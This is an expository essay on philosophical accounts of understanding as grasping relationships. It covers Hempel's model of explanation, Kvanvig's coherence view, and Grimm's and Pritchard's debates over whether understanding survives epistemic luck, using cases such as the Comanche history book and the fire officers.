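# Understanding as grasping relationships: Kvanvig, Grimm, de Regt and Khalifa, and what explanations of machine learning models should deliver

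## What the debate is about, and why philosophers of science long avoided it (1948 to 1994)

Understanding, as philosophers of science and of knowledge study it, is the state of a person who sees how things are connected, for example why a metal bar rusted or how a subway system works. Many philosophers hold that this state consists in grasping relationships, above all how one thing depends on another. They disagree about what grasping is. Jonathan Kvanvig ties it to the coherence of a body of information, Stephen Grimm to the ability to follow real dependences, Henk de Regt to theories that scientists can reason with, and Kareem Khalifa to scientific knowledge of an explanation. The dispute now also bears on machine learning, where people want explanations of what a model does and need some idea of what those explanations should deliver.

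### Knowing that, understanding why, understanding a subject

Someone who opens her fridge and finds the milk warm and the light out knows that the fridge has stopped, but she may have no idea why. When she discovers that a kettle has tripped the breaker on the fridge's circuit, she also understands why it stopped. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, uses a broken garbage disposal to make the same point, that knowing that something is so and understanding why it is so are different achievements, and people often have one without the other.

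Philosophers call the fridge's stopping the explanandum, the thing being explained, and the tripped breaker the explanans, what the explanation cites. A dependence connects the two, meaning that one is as it is because of the other. Causation is the main kind of dependence, but perhaps not the only kind. A statue's weight depends on the weight of its marble, though the marble does not first act on the statue.

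The owner of the fridge has gained understanding why, which philosophers also call explanatory understanding and which concerns one particular thing. A repairer who knows her way around fridges in general, and sees how compressor, coolant and thermostat affect one another, has objectual understanding, which is understanding of a whole subject matter. *Understanding* (Grimm 2009) uses the New York City subway as its example. English speakers also say things like "I understand that the class starts in an hour", but they are claiming little more than to know it, while hinting that they are open to correction.

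Grimm doubts that understanding why something happened is simply knowing its cause. In his example, a woman's knee jostles a coffee shop table and her coffee spills. Someone who was not there hears about it from a reliable witness, and so knows that the coffee spilled because of the jostling. The listener might still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether the cup would have stayed upright had nobody touched the table. These what-if questions concern how the explanandum would differ if the explanans were different, and the ability to answer them seems to be part of understanding why. Grimm claims only that someone can know a cause from testimony without having that ability. This would rarely happen in a case this simple, since almost any adult who hears about the knee could answer both questions.

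Grimm also uses the spill to bring understanding why and objectual understanding closer together. The cup and the table are a very small system, and a person who understands why the cup spilled sees what the difference between spilling and staying upright depended on, much as a person who understands the subway sees how its parts depend on one another. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, goes further and argues, against Kvanvig, that objectual understanding reduces to explanatory understanding.

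In the study of knowledge, a state is called factive if a person can be in it only when the claim in question is true. Knowledge is factive, because nobody can know that the fridge has stopped while it is running. Most writers think understanding why is also factive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who blames an arsonist for burning down his house when faulty wiring started the fire. The man does not understand why his house burned down.

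A Gettier case is one in which a belief is justified but true only by luck. Edmund Gettier published the original cases in 1963. Suppose a fridge has a display panel that has never failed. This morning the panel jams on "off", and an hour later the fridge stops for an unrelated reason. Someone who reads the panel at noon has a justified true belief that the fridge has stopped, but most philosophers deny that she knows it.

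### Hempel's model, and what it left out

For decades philosophers of science wrote a great deal about explanation but very little about understanding, the state an explanation is supposed to produce. This was largely because of Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the field after the Second World War. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treated an explanation as an argument. Its premises state particular conditions (C1 to Ck) and general laws (L1 to Lr), and its conclusion (E) describes the phenomenon to be explained. They set four requirements: E must follow logically from the premises; the premises must include general laws that the derivation needs; the premises must be testable by experiment or observation; and the premises must be true.

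The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates the model with Kevin McCain's example of a metal bar that begins to rust. The conditions are the moisture in the air and the bar's composition. A law links moisture and metal of that composition to the onset of rust. Together, the conditions and the law imply that the bar began to rust. Anyone who had these premises in time could have predicted the rust, and Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises could have been used to make such a prediction.

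Hempel and Oppenheim did not mention people in their four requirements because people mistake a sense of familiarity for understanding. An explanation can be sound without feeling familiar. The basic ideas of relativity theory, for example, are far stranger to most people than the phenomena they account for. Familiarity is not enough either. Some biologists explained life by a familiar-sounding "vital force", but they offered no laws about the force and no way to test for it. Similarly, if a town's morale collapses under long bombardment, people find that easy to "understand", but they would find it just as easy to "understand" if the town grew defiant. Since they would have the same feeling in either case, the feeling is no evidence for an explanation of what actually happened.

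Hempel returned to the worry in 1966. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that an answer may resolve someone's perplexity and still be "not adequate for the purposes of science". Conspiracy theories are an obvious example. Because an explanation that enlightens one person can baffle another, understanding also looked like a poor standard for scientific explanation, which was meant to be as impersonal as a mathematical proof.

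Hempel did keep a place for understanding. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he discusses John Dewey's observation, made while washing dishes, that soap bubbles came out from under upturned tumblers, grew, and then went back in. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped inside, which expanded and then contracted as it cooled. An argument from these facts and the gas laws shows that the bubbles' behavior was to be expected, and in that sense, Hempel wrote, it "enables us to understand why" the bubbles behaved as they did. In *Hempel on scientific understanding*, Hu (2021) collects further passages in which Hempel makes understanding the aim of scientific explanation. Hu asks how providing understanding can be what makes an explanation good if understanding varies with a person's abilities and the quality of an explanation does not.

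J. D. Trout thinks Hempel was inconsistent. De Regt reads him as identifying scientific understanding with explanation, which leaves the notion of understanding with no role of its own. Hu defends Hempel by proposing that a good explanation is one that would give understanding to ideal scientists, who can tell whether its premises are true, follow the derivation and apply the laws elsewhere. Hu admits that Hempel never made this argument. The quotations seem to settle that Hempel valued understanding, but he never explained what has to happen in a person's mind before an explanation produces it, and later theorists of explanation mostly didn't either.

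### Friedman's and Kim's replies

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, criticized that omission. Hempel had called understanding "pragmatic", which Friedman said could mean either psychological, having to do with people's thoughts and beliefs, or subjective, varying from one individual to the next. Understanding is plainly psychological, but that does not make it subjective. Rational belief is psychological too, yet evidence that makes it rational for one person to believe a claim presumably does so for anyone who has that evidence.

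Friedman also argued against Hempel's view that explanations provide understanding by showing that what they explain was to be expected. Someone who sees a barometer fall and knows the law that storms follow such falls has good reason to expect a storm, but does not thereby understand why it came. The view hardly makes sense for general laws, because a law does not happen at a particular time and so nobody can expect it beforehand. Friedman did not think familiarity explained understanding either, remarking that everyone is familiar with refrigerators but few people understand why they behave the way they do.

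His own proposal was that science increases understanding through unification, which reduces the number of independent facts that people have to accept as given. Before the kinetic theory of gases, people had to accept separately the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, the law of its diffusion, and the facts about its heat capacity. The theory derives all of them by applying the laws of mechanics to molecules, and the orbits of the planets and the fall of bodies near the earth follow from the same laws.

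Counting laws is difficult because anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman therefore counted only laws that scientists could have sufficient grounds to accept separately. A new law reduces a set of laws if adding it lowers the minimum number of separately acceptable laws needed to state the whole set. Joining four laws with "and" reduces nothing, because scientists can still accept each of the four on its own. This gave Friedman the objective measure of understanding he wanted. But it measures the laws a scientific community accepts, and a student could accept all of those laws without seeing how any of them follows from mechanics.

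Twenty years later Jaegwon Kim, in *Explanatory knowledge and metaphysical dependence* (1994), saw little improvement. He argued that people want explanations because they want to understand, so a theory of explanation that leaves out understanding is deeply mistaken. In a passage that Grimm quotes, Kim complains that philosophers mention understanding at the outset, but it seems "quickly to be lost sight of when serious theory construction begins". He had no theory to offer either, and wrote that "one scarcely knows where to begin." Epistemologists might have helped, but they were busy with knowledge of single facts, even though several scholars of ancient philosophy think that the Greek *episteme*, from which epistemology takes its name, meant something closer to understanding.

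Grimm adds that philosophers had been relying on understanding to judge theories of explanation. Anyone can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the position of the sun and the laws of optics. The derivation satisfies Hempel's requirements, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height. Critics raised this case against Hempel because the derivation gives no understanding of why the pole is as tall as it is. If understanding is the test of a theory of explanation, then understanding needs its own account. A Hempelian might answer that the intuition is about causes and that the word "understanding" adds nothing to it, which is roughly the position the later debate has been about.

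By then philosophers had several models of explanation to choose from. On Hempel's law-based model, explaining something means deriving it from laws and conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* covers rivals including Wesley Salmon's causal model, on which explaining something means tracing the causal processes that produced it. Friedman and Philip Kitcher defended the unificationist model, on which explaining means accounting for many phenomena with few assumptions. On James Woodward's interventionist model, set out at length in 2003, an explanation shows how the thing explained would change if someone intervened on the factors it depends on. This model is the closest to Grimm's what-if questions. These are all theories of what an explanation is, and a person can be given an explanation of any of these kinds without grasping it.

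### Relations among beliefs and relations in the world

Kim left the later debate a useful distinction about what a person grasps when she understands. On Hempel's account, someone who understands why the bar rusted sees that one sentence follows from others. She grasps a relation among the contents of her beliefs, and explaining consists in rearranging what she already accepts. As Kim put it, "all action takes place within the epistemic system". He called this view explanatory internalism. An explanatory externalist holds that she grasps a relation between the moisture and the rust themselves, which would exist whether or not anybody had beliefs about it.

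Both views face a difficulty. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs may fit together well, so an internalist has to add a further requirement, such as truth, to deny that he understands. An externalist can deny it because the connections he thinks he sees do not exist. But the externalist then has to explain how a mind grasps a dependence, which nobody can see in the way they see a colour.

In 2014, John Greco drew a further distinction between the object of understanding, which is the thing understood, and its vehicle, which represents that thing. When a visitor uses a good map of Midtown Manhattan to grasp how the streets and landmarks lie, the object is the layout of Midtown and the vehicle is the map. If she studied the map's colours and typefaces instead, the map would become the object. People understand the world by means of beliefs, theories and diagrams, but it does not follow that these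 are what they understand. The distinction also allows mixed views. In *Depth* (2008), for example, Michael Strevens holds that a person grasps a deductive argument, and that the entailment in the argument mirrors a causal process in the world.

Some cases remain hard for the externalist to explain. People understand Greek mythology, and a historian of chemistry may understand phlogiston theory, the abandoned theory that burning things give off a special substance. But phlogiston does not exist, so she cannot be related to it. In 2009 Grimm thought that such cases favoured taking the object of understanding to be an abstract representation, though he did not try to settle the matter. A remark by Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, suggests a better answer. A person can understand what a theory says without believing that it describes the world, but that alone does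 not give them an understanding of why anything happens. The historian, for example, does not learn why wood burns by understanding phlogiston theory.

The four accounts fit these distinctions fairly well. Kvanvig writes of explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information and compares them to coherence, which puts him with the internalists. Grimm, in his later work, is an externalist who takes the objects of understanding to be dependences. De Regt emphasizes the vehicle, since he asks what a theory must be like for particular scientists to be able to use it. Khalifa demands knowledge of correct explanations, which ties understanding to the world because knowledge requires truth.

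### Where the four accounts disagree

Interest in understanding revived after 2000, partly because de Regt distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. The four philosophers disagree about what a person grasps, and it has proved harder to say what grasping is. "Grasping" and "seeing" are metaphors. In his dissertation, Grimm explained them as an ability to anticipate how a change in one thing would lead to a change in another, and he credited people with a special faculty for it. De Regt explains grasping in terms of scientists' skill in working with theories. Khalifa suspects that a good account of scientific knowledge already covers whatever is worth keeping in the metaphor.

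Another question is whether someone can understand why something happens if they have the right explanation only by luck. Suppose a printer garbles a repair manual, and the garbled page happens to explain correctly why a model of fridge stops working. A reader who follows the page and can answer every what-if question about the fault has a true account only by accident, so on the usual view of Gettier cases she does not know why the fridge stopped. Hannon lists Grimm and Khalifa among those who take understanding to be a kind of knowledge, and Kvanvig and de Regt among those who deny it. Anyone who takes it to be a kind of knowledge should expect luck that rules out knowledge to rule out understanding too.

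The four also disagree about whether understanding requires truth. The arsonist case makes it seem obvious that a false account brings no understanding. Yet physicists explain the behaviour of gases with a model that treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, although real molecules have size and do attract one another. Anyone who says that understanding requires truth has to explain how physicists gain understanding from that model.

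## Kvanvig in 2003: seeing how a body of information fits together

Most people assume that knowing something is better than merely having a true belief about it, and philosophers have written far more about knowledge than about any other mental achievement. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Kvanvig asked whether knowledge deserves this esteem and attention. He concluded that knowledge is no more valuable than some of its parts, and that understanding has the special value people had attributed to knowledge.

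### Why knowledge may be worth no more than its parts

The question comes from Plato's *Meno*. A man who knows the road to the Greek town of Larissa will get there, but so will a man who has only a correct opinion about the road. In his opening chapter, *The Value of Knowledge Is External to It*, Kvanvig accepts Socrates' point that knowledge and correct opinion are equally useful. He compares knowledge to hexed salt, which dissolves in water because it is salt, not because of the hex. Similarly, a traveller who knows the road arrives because knowing the road includes having a true belief about it.

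Not everyone accepts that knowledge and true belief are equally useful. In *Epistemic Value*, Haddock, Millar and Pritchard (2009) describe Timothy Williamson's reply that later evidence is less likely to undermine knowledge than a merely true belief. A man who guessed the route may reasonably turn back if the road starts to bend the wrong way. Socrates himself compared true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which wander off unless someone ties them down. But a stubborn man who guessed right would also keep going, so knowledge isn't the only source of this advantage.

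Kvanvig then made the question harder. Suppose knowledge consists of true belief, justification, and whatever else excludes Gettier cases. If knowledge has a value of its own, it should be worth more than any incomplete set of these parts, just as a diamond ring should be worth more than the loose diamond.

Kvanvig used the swamping problem, which Linda Zagzebski and others had raised before him, to challenge the obvious suggestion that justification gives knowledge its extra value over true belief. The problem arises for reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight. Suppose two cups of espresso taste exactly the same, but one came from a machine that nearly always makes good espresso and the other from a machine that seldom does. Before tasting them, a customer has a reason to prefer the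 cup from the more reliable machine, but she loses that reason once she knows that both are good. Similarly, reliability matters as a means to truth, so it seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true.

Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson answer in *Epistemic Value* that a true belief from a reliable process makes the person's next belief of that kind more likely to be true. The customer with the better machine can expect another good espresso tomorrow. This is a real benefit, but it looks like a reason to value the machine rather than today's cup.

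Kvanvig thought that truth swamps the value of only some kinds of justification. Riggs, in his review of *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, explains one exception by comparing it to a good motive, which is valuable because of what it aims at, even when it is unlikely to succeed. Someone who does her best, by her own lights, to reach the truth has something valuable besides the truth. Kvanvig makes another exception for beliefs that display an intellectual virtue. He therefore grants that some justified true beliefs are worth more than mere true beliefs, so his argument against the special value of knowledge has to rest on Gettier cases.

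A theory of knowledge needs a further condition to exclude those cases. One early proposal was that knowledge must not depend on reasoning from a falsehood. Avoiding such reasoning seems worthwhile, but the condition did not exclude enough cases, and philosophers replaced it with increasingly elaborate ones. In *Responses to Critics* (2009), Kvanvig uses an old example to show the problem with these conditions. You watch your friend Tom steal a library book. His mother, who is deranged, tells the police that the thief was Tom's twin, Buck. The usual verdict is that you still know Tom did it if the police have a long file on her inventions, but not if they have no file and must take her story seriously. You saw the same theft in both versions, and you are right in both. A condition that gave these verdicts would have to depend on the police file, and it is hard to see why anyone should want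 their beliefs to satisfy it.

DePaul and Grimm (2007), in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, call this pattern "Kvanvig's Rule": the better a condition excludes Gettier cases, the less likely it is to describe anything worth pursuing. In the chapter *Knowledge and Understanding*, Kvanvig himself concludes that knowledge is valuable but that some of its parts account for all of its value.

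John Greco objects in *Epistemic Value* that this is an unfair test, because hardly anyone had thought of Gettier cases before 1963, so ordinary people can't have believed that knowledge is worth more than justified true belief. Kvanvig replies in *Responses to Critics* that the way people talk can reveal an assumption they have never considered. If you say that you know who is speaking on the stage, you will be puzzled when someone tells you to go and check. The holder of a lottery ticket may be justified in believing that it will lose, but she should still look up the result. People treat only knowledge as permission to stop inquiring. This is decent evidence that they treat knowledge as special, though it doesn't show that they expect each part of knowledge to add some value.

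### Grasping how beliefs fit together

For Kvanvig, understanding a subject means having a large body of information about it and grasping the explanatory and other "coherence-making" relations within that information. He means objectual understanding, the kind a person might have of physics, her husband or small-town Texas. Most of the information must be true, although he allows some false beliefs at the edges of the subject.

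In *The Value of Understanding* (2009), Kvanvig names three sorts of relation: logical, probabilistic and explanatory. Suppose that a newcomer to a harbour town believes the following:

- High water comes about every 12 hours and 25 minutes.
- This morning's high water came at six.
- The highest tides of the month come around new moon and full moon.
- The moon is full today.
- A storm will arrive this evening.
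- The quay sometimes floods.

All six beliefs may be true, and she may still hold them as six separate facts. A neighbour who has fished there for years sees how they fit together. The first two beliefs entail that the water will be high again at about 6.25 this evening, which is a logical connection. A full moon and a storm on the way make it likely that the quay will flood tonight, which is a probabilistic connection. The neighbour also sees explanatory connections. Tides are highest around full moon because the sun and moon then pull along the same line, and a storm raises the water further because the air pressure falls and the wind drives the sea ashore. He can work out that the same storm a week later would be much less likely to flood the quay.

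The newcomer would not catch up with him just by adding these connections to her list. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, a survey with the same title as Kvanvig's chapter, recalls Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and a Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument, and also accepts that if they are true, the conclusion must be true. He still fails to see that the conclusion follows, however many such statements Achilles adds to the premises. The newcomer could likewise memorise the sentence "the quay floods because of the moon and the storm" without seeing how either raises the water. Kvanvig requires her to have seen the connection already, so it is not enough that the connection exists or that she could find it with a little effort.

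This resembles the coherence theory of justification, which holds that a belief is justified when it fits well with the rest of what a person believes. Riggs points out that because Kvanvig requires the information to be true, he does not have to credit a conspiracy theorist with understanding. Once the information is true, understanding depends on what is in the person's mind, namely whether she grasps how the pieces are related.

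Kvanvig thought that understanding could therefore have the value that knowledge lacked. The newcomer's true beliefs about the tides are worth having, but she still lacks her neighbour's grasp of how they connect, so that grasp has value beyond the value of true belief. If Kvanvig is also right that a reader who acquires a correct history of the Comanche by luck can still understand it, then understanding doesn't need a contrived condition to rule out luck, and each part of it would contribute to its value.

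Riggs found this promising but sketchy. He wanted a much fuller account of grasping before he could be confident that understanding avoids the objections Kvanvig had raised against knowledge. The harbour example supports his criticism, because it shows which connections the neighbour grasps without explaining what it is to grasp them.

### How Kvanvig restated the view

In his 2009 chapter, Kvanvig relies less on a definition and more on what people consider when they judge whether someone knows or understands something. For knowledge, they consider evidence, reliability and whether she is right by accident, while for understanding they consider how much of the subject's structure she grasps. He admits that English speakers often use "know" and "understand" interchangeably, and he offers to change his terms if anyone shows that the words are synonyms. He also says that the beliefs involved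 must be justified, which he had not stressed in the book.

Kvanvig argues in the chapter that understanding a subject, or objectual understanding, is different from understanding why things happen in it. His example is an electron that is equally likely to go left or right, with no hidden factor that settles which. If it goes left, nothing caused it to go left rather than right, so nobody can understand why it did. Yet a physicist can understand the system very well. Kvanvig concludes that objectual understanding does not reduce to understanding why. Khalifa would later claim that it does. A defender of the reduction could answer that the physicist understands why the two chances are equal, and that her understanding of the system consists in that explanation. Kvanvig's example shows only that she can understand the system without being able to explain every event in it.

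Kvanvig later changed his account of why understanding is valuable. In 2009 he said that knowledge licenses people to stop inquiring. In 2011, Grimm reports, he suggested that people stop when the pieces of a puzzle come together, and that understanding is therefore a plausible goal of inquiry. Grimm develops this into the proposal that making sense of things is valuable because it satisfies a natural desire, though he is not sure Kvanvig would accept this version. Grimm then objects that the experience of things falling into place is a poor reason to stop. Someone who sees how to join nine dots with four straight lines has finished the puzzle, but someone to whom astrology suddenly makes sense should keep looking, because people want to make sense of the world as it is.

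By 2018, in *Knowledge, understanding, and reasons for belief*, Kvanvig was asking the broader question of whether one of three goods (knowledge, understanding and having good reasons) is more basic than the others. He thinks the prospects of reducing them to one are dim, but he doesn't rule it out. This is more cautious than his 2003 book, which set out to find the one achievement with special value.

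### Is understanding worth more than knowledge?

DePaul and Grimm attack the argument at several points. Kvanvig had claimed that belief aims only at truth, so a feature of a belief could be valuable only if it had some relation to truth. He compared denying this to prizing a baseball player for how often he touches home plate on his way to first base. DePaul and Grimm reply that other sports have more than one aim. Ski jumpers earn points for distance and for style, and a strong jumper with poor form can go farthest and still lose. Bull riders must stay on for eight seconds, and style then helps decide who wins. Spurring the bull earns style points but makes it harder to stay on. Inquiry might similarly aim at being justified as well as being right.

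These comparisons show that inquiry could have two aims, and Kvanvig needs an argument that it has only one. But they do little to weaken his conclusion. He had already granted that some kinds of justification add value to a true belief, and the police file would be just as irrelevant even if every kind did.

DePaul and Grimm's objection to the Gettier step is more serious. Kvanvig assumes that if knowledge is good, a correct analysis of it will describe something people can recognise as good. DePaul and Grimm see no reason to believe this. They compare Kvanvig's reasoning to G. E. Moore's argument that "good" has no definition in natural terms, because people can always ask whether a thing that fits the definition really is good. Most philosophers reject Moore's argument, since a definition can be correct without being obvious. A person who loves a song would not see what is good about it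 in a table of air pressures, even if the table described the song completely. Williamson had also noticed how ugly the analyses of knowledge are, but unlike Kvanvig he concluded that knowledge is valuable and has no analysis.

So the ugliness of an analysis is weak evidence that knowledge lacks value. But Kvanvig's example of the stolen book doesn't depend on ugliness. Two people differ only in what the police have on file, and Kvanvig asks why anyone would rather be one than the other. DePaul and Grimm's objection leaves that question unanswered.

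They also argue that luck can ruin understanding just as it ruins knowledge. If they are right, an account of understanding needs its own clause about luck, and Kvanvig's reasoning would count against understanding too.

Duncan Pritchard defends the special value of understanding differently, in an argument that Carter and Gordon set out in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*. He holds that achievements are worth having for their own sake. He counts a success as an achievement, in his strong sense, only if it is due to a person's ability and either overcomes a significant obstacle or draws on significant skill. Knowledge need not be an achievement. A visitor to Chicago can learn where the Sears Tower is by asking a local, who deserves most of the credit. But Pritchard thinks that understanding why something happened is always an achievement, because the person has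 to piece the explanation together for herself. A young child who hears that faulty wiring burned the house down knows the cause without understanding why the house burned.

This fits Kvanvig's remark, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people ordinarily think of understanding as a milestone they reach through long effort. But much understanding takes hardly any effort. In one of Carter and Gordon's examples, a woman works out that her tumble-dryer has stopped because it is unplugged. In another, a novice fire officer who is not especially bright notices faulty wiring and understands why a house burned down, because his course covered wiring in its first few days. Neither overcomes a significant obstacle or shows much skill. Pritchard could deny that they understand, but then he would have to deny most of the understanding that people ordinarily credit to one another.

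Grimm adds that knowledge can be an achievement too, as when a detective works for months to find out who committed a murder. He also doubts that the person who understands always deserves the credit. If a fire chief investigates a house fire and tells the owner that the wiring caused it, the owner may come to understand why his house burned down, although the chief did nearly all the work. Perhaps the owner deserves credit for grasping the explanation and the chief for its being true. But in the *Meno*, Socrates leads a slave boy through a geometrical proof one step at a time, and even the boy's grasp of it seems to be mostly Socrates' doing.

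Carter and Gordon conclude that the special value belongs to rich objectual understanding, which covers a wide subject and lets a person answer many what-if questions and fit in new information easily. The novice's understanding of the fire seems unremarkable because he knows little about combustion. A scientist who has studied combustion for years may also name faulty wiring as the cause, but she can say far more about how it started the fire. Their view is close to Kvanvig's but narrower, since small pieces of understanding may have no special value. The scientist also knows much more than the novice, in addition to grasping more connections, so the comparison cannot show that grasping is what makes her understanding more valuable.

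Khalifa denies that understanding has any special value. He rejects Kvanvig's appeal to coherence and holds that understanding why something happened is scientific knowledge of an explanation, so on his account it can't be worth more than that knowledge. Grimm notes that if understanding is a kind of knowledge, asking why it is more valuable than knowledge is like asking why jogging is more valuable than exercise. He therefore compares understanding why a house burned down with merely knowing that it burned down because of faulty wiring. He thinks understanding is better because someone who grasps how one thing depends on another has a mind that reflects the world more deeply and can better predict and control what happens. Khalifa could agree that such a person is better off and say that she simply knows more about the explanation. The fisherman is better placed than the newcomer on either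 view. To show that the fisherman has something other than more knowledge, Kvanvig needs cases in which a person understands a subject without knowing the truths about it, which is why so much of the debate turned to luck.

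## Can understanding come by luck? The dispute from 2003 to 2019

In Kvanvig's best-known case, a reader wants to learn about the Comanche, who once dominated the southern plains of North America. Most of the history books within her reach are full of errors, but by luck she picks an accurate one. Afterwards she can answer any question about the Comanche correctly, from memory and without guessing. Kvanvig held in 2003 that she understands why the Comanche dominated the plains but does not know why, because she could easily have picked an inaccurate book and believed it instead.

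If he is right, understanding is not a kind of knowledge. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding* (2018), set out his argument in steps. Knowing a body of information involves knowing a number of the truths in it. Knowing a truth requires a non-accidental connection between mind and world, but understanding does not require one. So a person can understand a body of information without knowing it.

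Most of the dispute is about the third step. Kvanvig supports it with the Comanche case and with his general account, on which someone who has true information needs only to grasp how it fits together to understand. He applies the same reasoning to an example of Richard Foley's, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a man with true beliefs about almost everything. Foley thought this Swampman would know a great deal. Kvanvig thinks he would understand a great deal but would not know it.

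### Grimm's reply

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, observes that philosophers of science generally took understanding to be a kind of knowledge, though they disagreed about which kind. Nearly every major epistemologist who had thought seriously about understanding denied that it was knowledge. Grimm sides with the philosophers of science and begins with two cases in which luck seems to destroy understanding.

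In the first, the CIA slips a hallucinogen into Albert's coffee. Albert "sees" his dog bump into a table and a vase crash to the floor. By coincidence, this is really happening in front of him. His beliefs about the dog and the vase are true, and the vase did fall because the dog bumped the table. Grimm denies that Albert understands why it fell, since the drug could as easily have shown him a cat or a Frisbee hitting the table. Grimm also gives a version without drugs, for anyone who doubts that a hallucination can be about a real dog. Albert's roommate Stan wrongly believes that he broke the vase himself during a rough night, so he makes up a story blaming the dog. The story happens to be true, and someone believes him.

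In the second case, a blacksmith usually heats his anvil until a chestnut lying on it bursts, and for fun he times his hammer to graze the nut at that moment. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the blow itself shatters the chestnut. Becky, who is passing, concludes that the hammer broke it. She is right, but on almost any other day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm compares her to the driver in a famous example by Alvin Goldman. The driver is in an area full of barn fronts with nothing behind them and happens to stop at the only real barn. Most epistemologists deny that the driver knows it is a barn, and Grimm thinks that Becky likewise fails to understand why the chestnut shattered.

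Kvanvig could accept both verdicts, because he needs only one case of understanding without knowledge. Grimm therefore returns to the Comanche book and separates two ways a reader might be lucky. She might have a bad source, one more likely than not to be wrong about the subject. Or she might have a good source in a bad environment, where most of the other sources within easy reach are bad. Someone who asks for directions at a crossroads is in a bad environment if eleven of the twelve people there would send him the wrong way, even if he happens to ask the twelfth.

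Grimm draws up one chart for Kvanvig's view and another for his own. Together they look like this:

| Source | Environment | Kvanvig, as Grimm reads him | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Knowledge and understanding | Knowledge and understanding |
| Good | Bad | Understanding without knowledge | Both or neither, depending on the details |
| Bad | Good | Understanding without knowledge | Neither |
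| Bad | Bad | Understanding without knowledge | Neither |

The entries show what is possible in each situation. A person with a good source in a good environment may still fail to know something, for example because she overlooks evidence against it.

Grimm's argument about bad sources starts with a book that explains why the Comanche dominated the plains. Suppose it claims that they had a barter economy, that barter makes people competitive and cunning, and that these traits win battles. (Grimm invented this history for the example.) Suppose all of this is true, but the author based the claim about barter on a single sample. Grimm says that the author does not understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, and that it is then hard to see how a reader could gain that understanding from the book.

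Kvanvig can agree that the author lacks understanding and still credit the reader with it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he requires a person's beliefs to accord with the evidence she has. The author's belief does not, since one sample is poor evidence, but the reader has no reason to distrust a textbook.

In Grimm's next example, the book contains only facts and the reader works out the explanation herself, so the example does not depend on the author's understanding. The author did no research and invented every claim, but by coincidence they are all true. Grimm grants that the reader has achieved something by piecing the facts together. He denies that she understands why the Comanche dominated the plains, because her connection to the Comanche is too accidental. He adds a "swampbook", an exact copy of a normal history book that lightning produces from swamp matter.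 He thinks its readers would understand how the story fits together, or perhaps how things might go for some possible tribe. This is a plausible description of what they grasp, though Kvanvig could reply that the story is also true of the actual tribe and that the readers believe it.

The remaining possibility, a good book among bad ones, is the best case for Kvanvig. But Grimm argues that the reader may have knowledge as well as understanding, borrowing an example from John Hawthorne. Six children each pick one of six books at random and look up the capital of Austria. One reads "Vienna", while the others read "Belgrade", "Lisbon" and so on. When Hawthorne asked people which of the children knew the capital, they picked the one who read "Vienna" rather than answering "none of them", even though that child got the right book by luck.

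Grimm then varies the details. People would be much less inclined to say that the child knows if all six books had been written with a Ouija board. They would also be less inclined if the child had already read twenty books of falsehoods about capitals and believed every one. If the Comanche reader had just read and believed twenty books of lies about dinosaurs, space exploration and other subjects, Grimm would be less tempted to say that she knows about the Comanche, and equally less tempted to say that she understands. He concludes that knowledge and understanding vary together, and that Kvanvig has not produced a case of one without the other.

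The chestnut case does not fit this conclusion neatly, because Grimm introduced it as a bad environment in which Becky lacks understanding, but he later allows that a reader in a bad environment may understand. One difference is that Becky's method is partly at fault, since watching the hammer is a poor way to find out what breaks chestnuts in that shop. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, notice another. The blacksmith had to depart from his routine for Becky to be right, whereas an honest informant in a crowd of liars is doing what he always does. Grimm's broader claim survives either way, since it requires only that Becky have both knowledge and understanding or neither.

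### Luck in the source and luck in the surroundings

Kvanvig maintained his position in 2009, describing a reader whose book on Comanche history is full of false sentences, but whose dyslexia miraculously turns them all into true ones. He says that she can still come to understand the subject, provided that her beliefs are true, fit her evidence, and connect in her mind in the right way.

Few philosophers have followed him this far. It is hard to believe that a person could learn why anything happened by misreading a book of falsehoods. But she could pass the same examination as a reader who studied the subject properly, so anyone who denies that she understands has to explain what she lacks. Grimm answers that she lacks a firm enough connection to the Comanche themselves. For Kvanvig, that connection matters to knowledge, and requiring it for understanding too would assume what Grimm is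 trying to prove.

Pritchard (2009), in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, and Alison Hills, in later work, take a position between the two. Suppose a woman comes home to find that her house has burned down. Several people in fire officers' uniforms are standing outside, but only one is a real officer. The others are on their way to a fancy-dress party and would invent a cause if she asked them. She happens to ask the real officer, who tells her that faulty wiring started the fire. On this middle view, she can understand why her house burned down, but she does not know why, because she could easily have asked one of the others.

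Pritchard calls this environmental luck. He contrasts it with the luck in ordinary Gettier cases, such as if the woman had asked one of the partygoers and he had guessed "faulty wiring". In that case she would neither know nor understand. On the middle view, then, both kinds of luck rule out knowledge, but only luck involving a bad source rules out understanding.

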